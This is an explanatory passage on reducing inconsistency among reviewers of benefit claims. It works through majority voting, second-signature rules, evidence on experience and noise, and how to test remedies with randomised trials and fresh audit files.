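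Adding reviewers reduces random error but requires many more readings. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes, two majority votes of three reviewers on the same file would still differ 26% of the time, compared with 37.5% for two decisions by one reviewer. The office should therefore save extra readings for the types of claim on which reviewers often change their minds, and keep each reviewer from seeing the others' answers.

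Requiring a second signature only for overrides would be a mistake. With the same reviewers, a claimant who deserved an override would get one 56% of the time instead of 75%, and a claimant who didn't would get one 6% of the time instead of 25%. The office's figures might therefore look better while more people wrongly lost their payments.

Giving difficult claims to experienced staff may not help either. Kahneman and colleagues measured noise in ten kinds of decision at two financial companies. It averaged 48% at one and 60% at the other, and experience did not appear to reduce it. But Norris found that Canadian judges became more consistent over time, so experience may matter more in some jobs than in others.

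If reviewers agree only because they see the output, the office could ask them to record a decision before they see it. The Canadian check shows that officers can work this way, but not that it leads to better decisions. The office could test this or any other remedy on a random half of its reviewers, then audit everyone again. The second audit should use new files, because reviewers who had discussed the original 60 claims might agree on those without having become more consistent in their other work.
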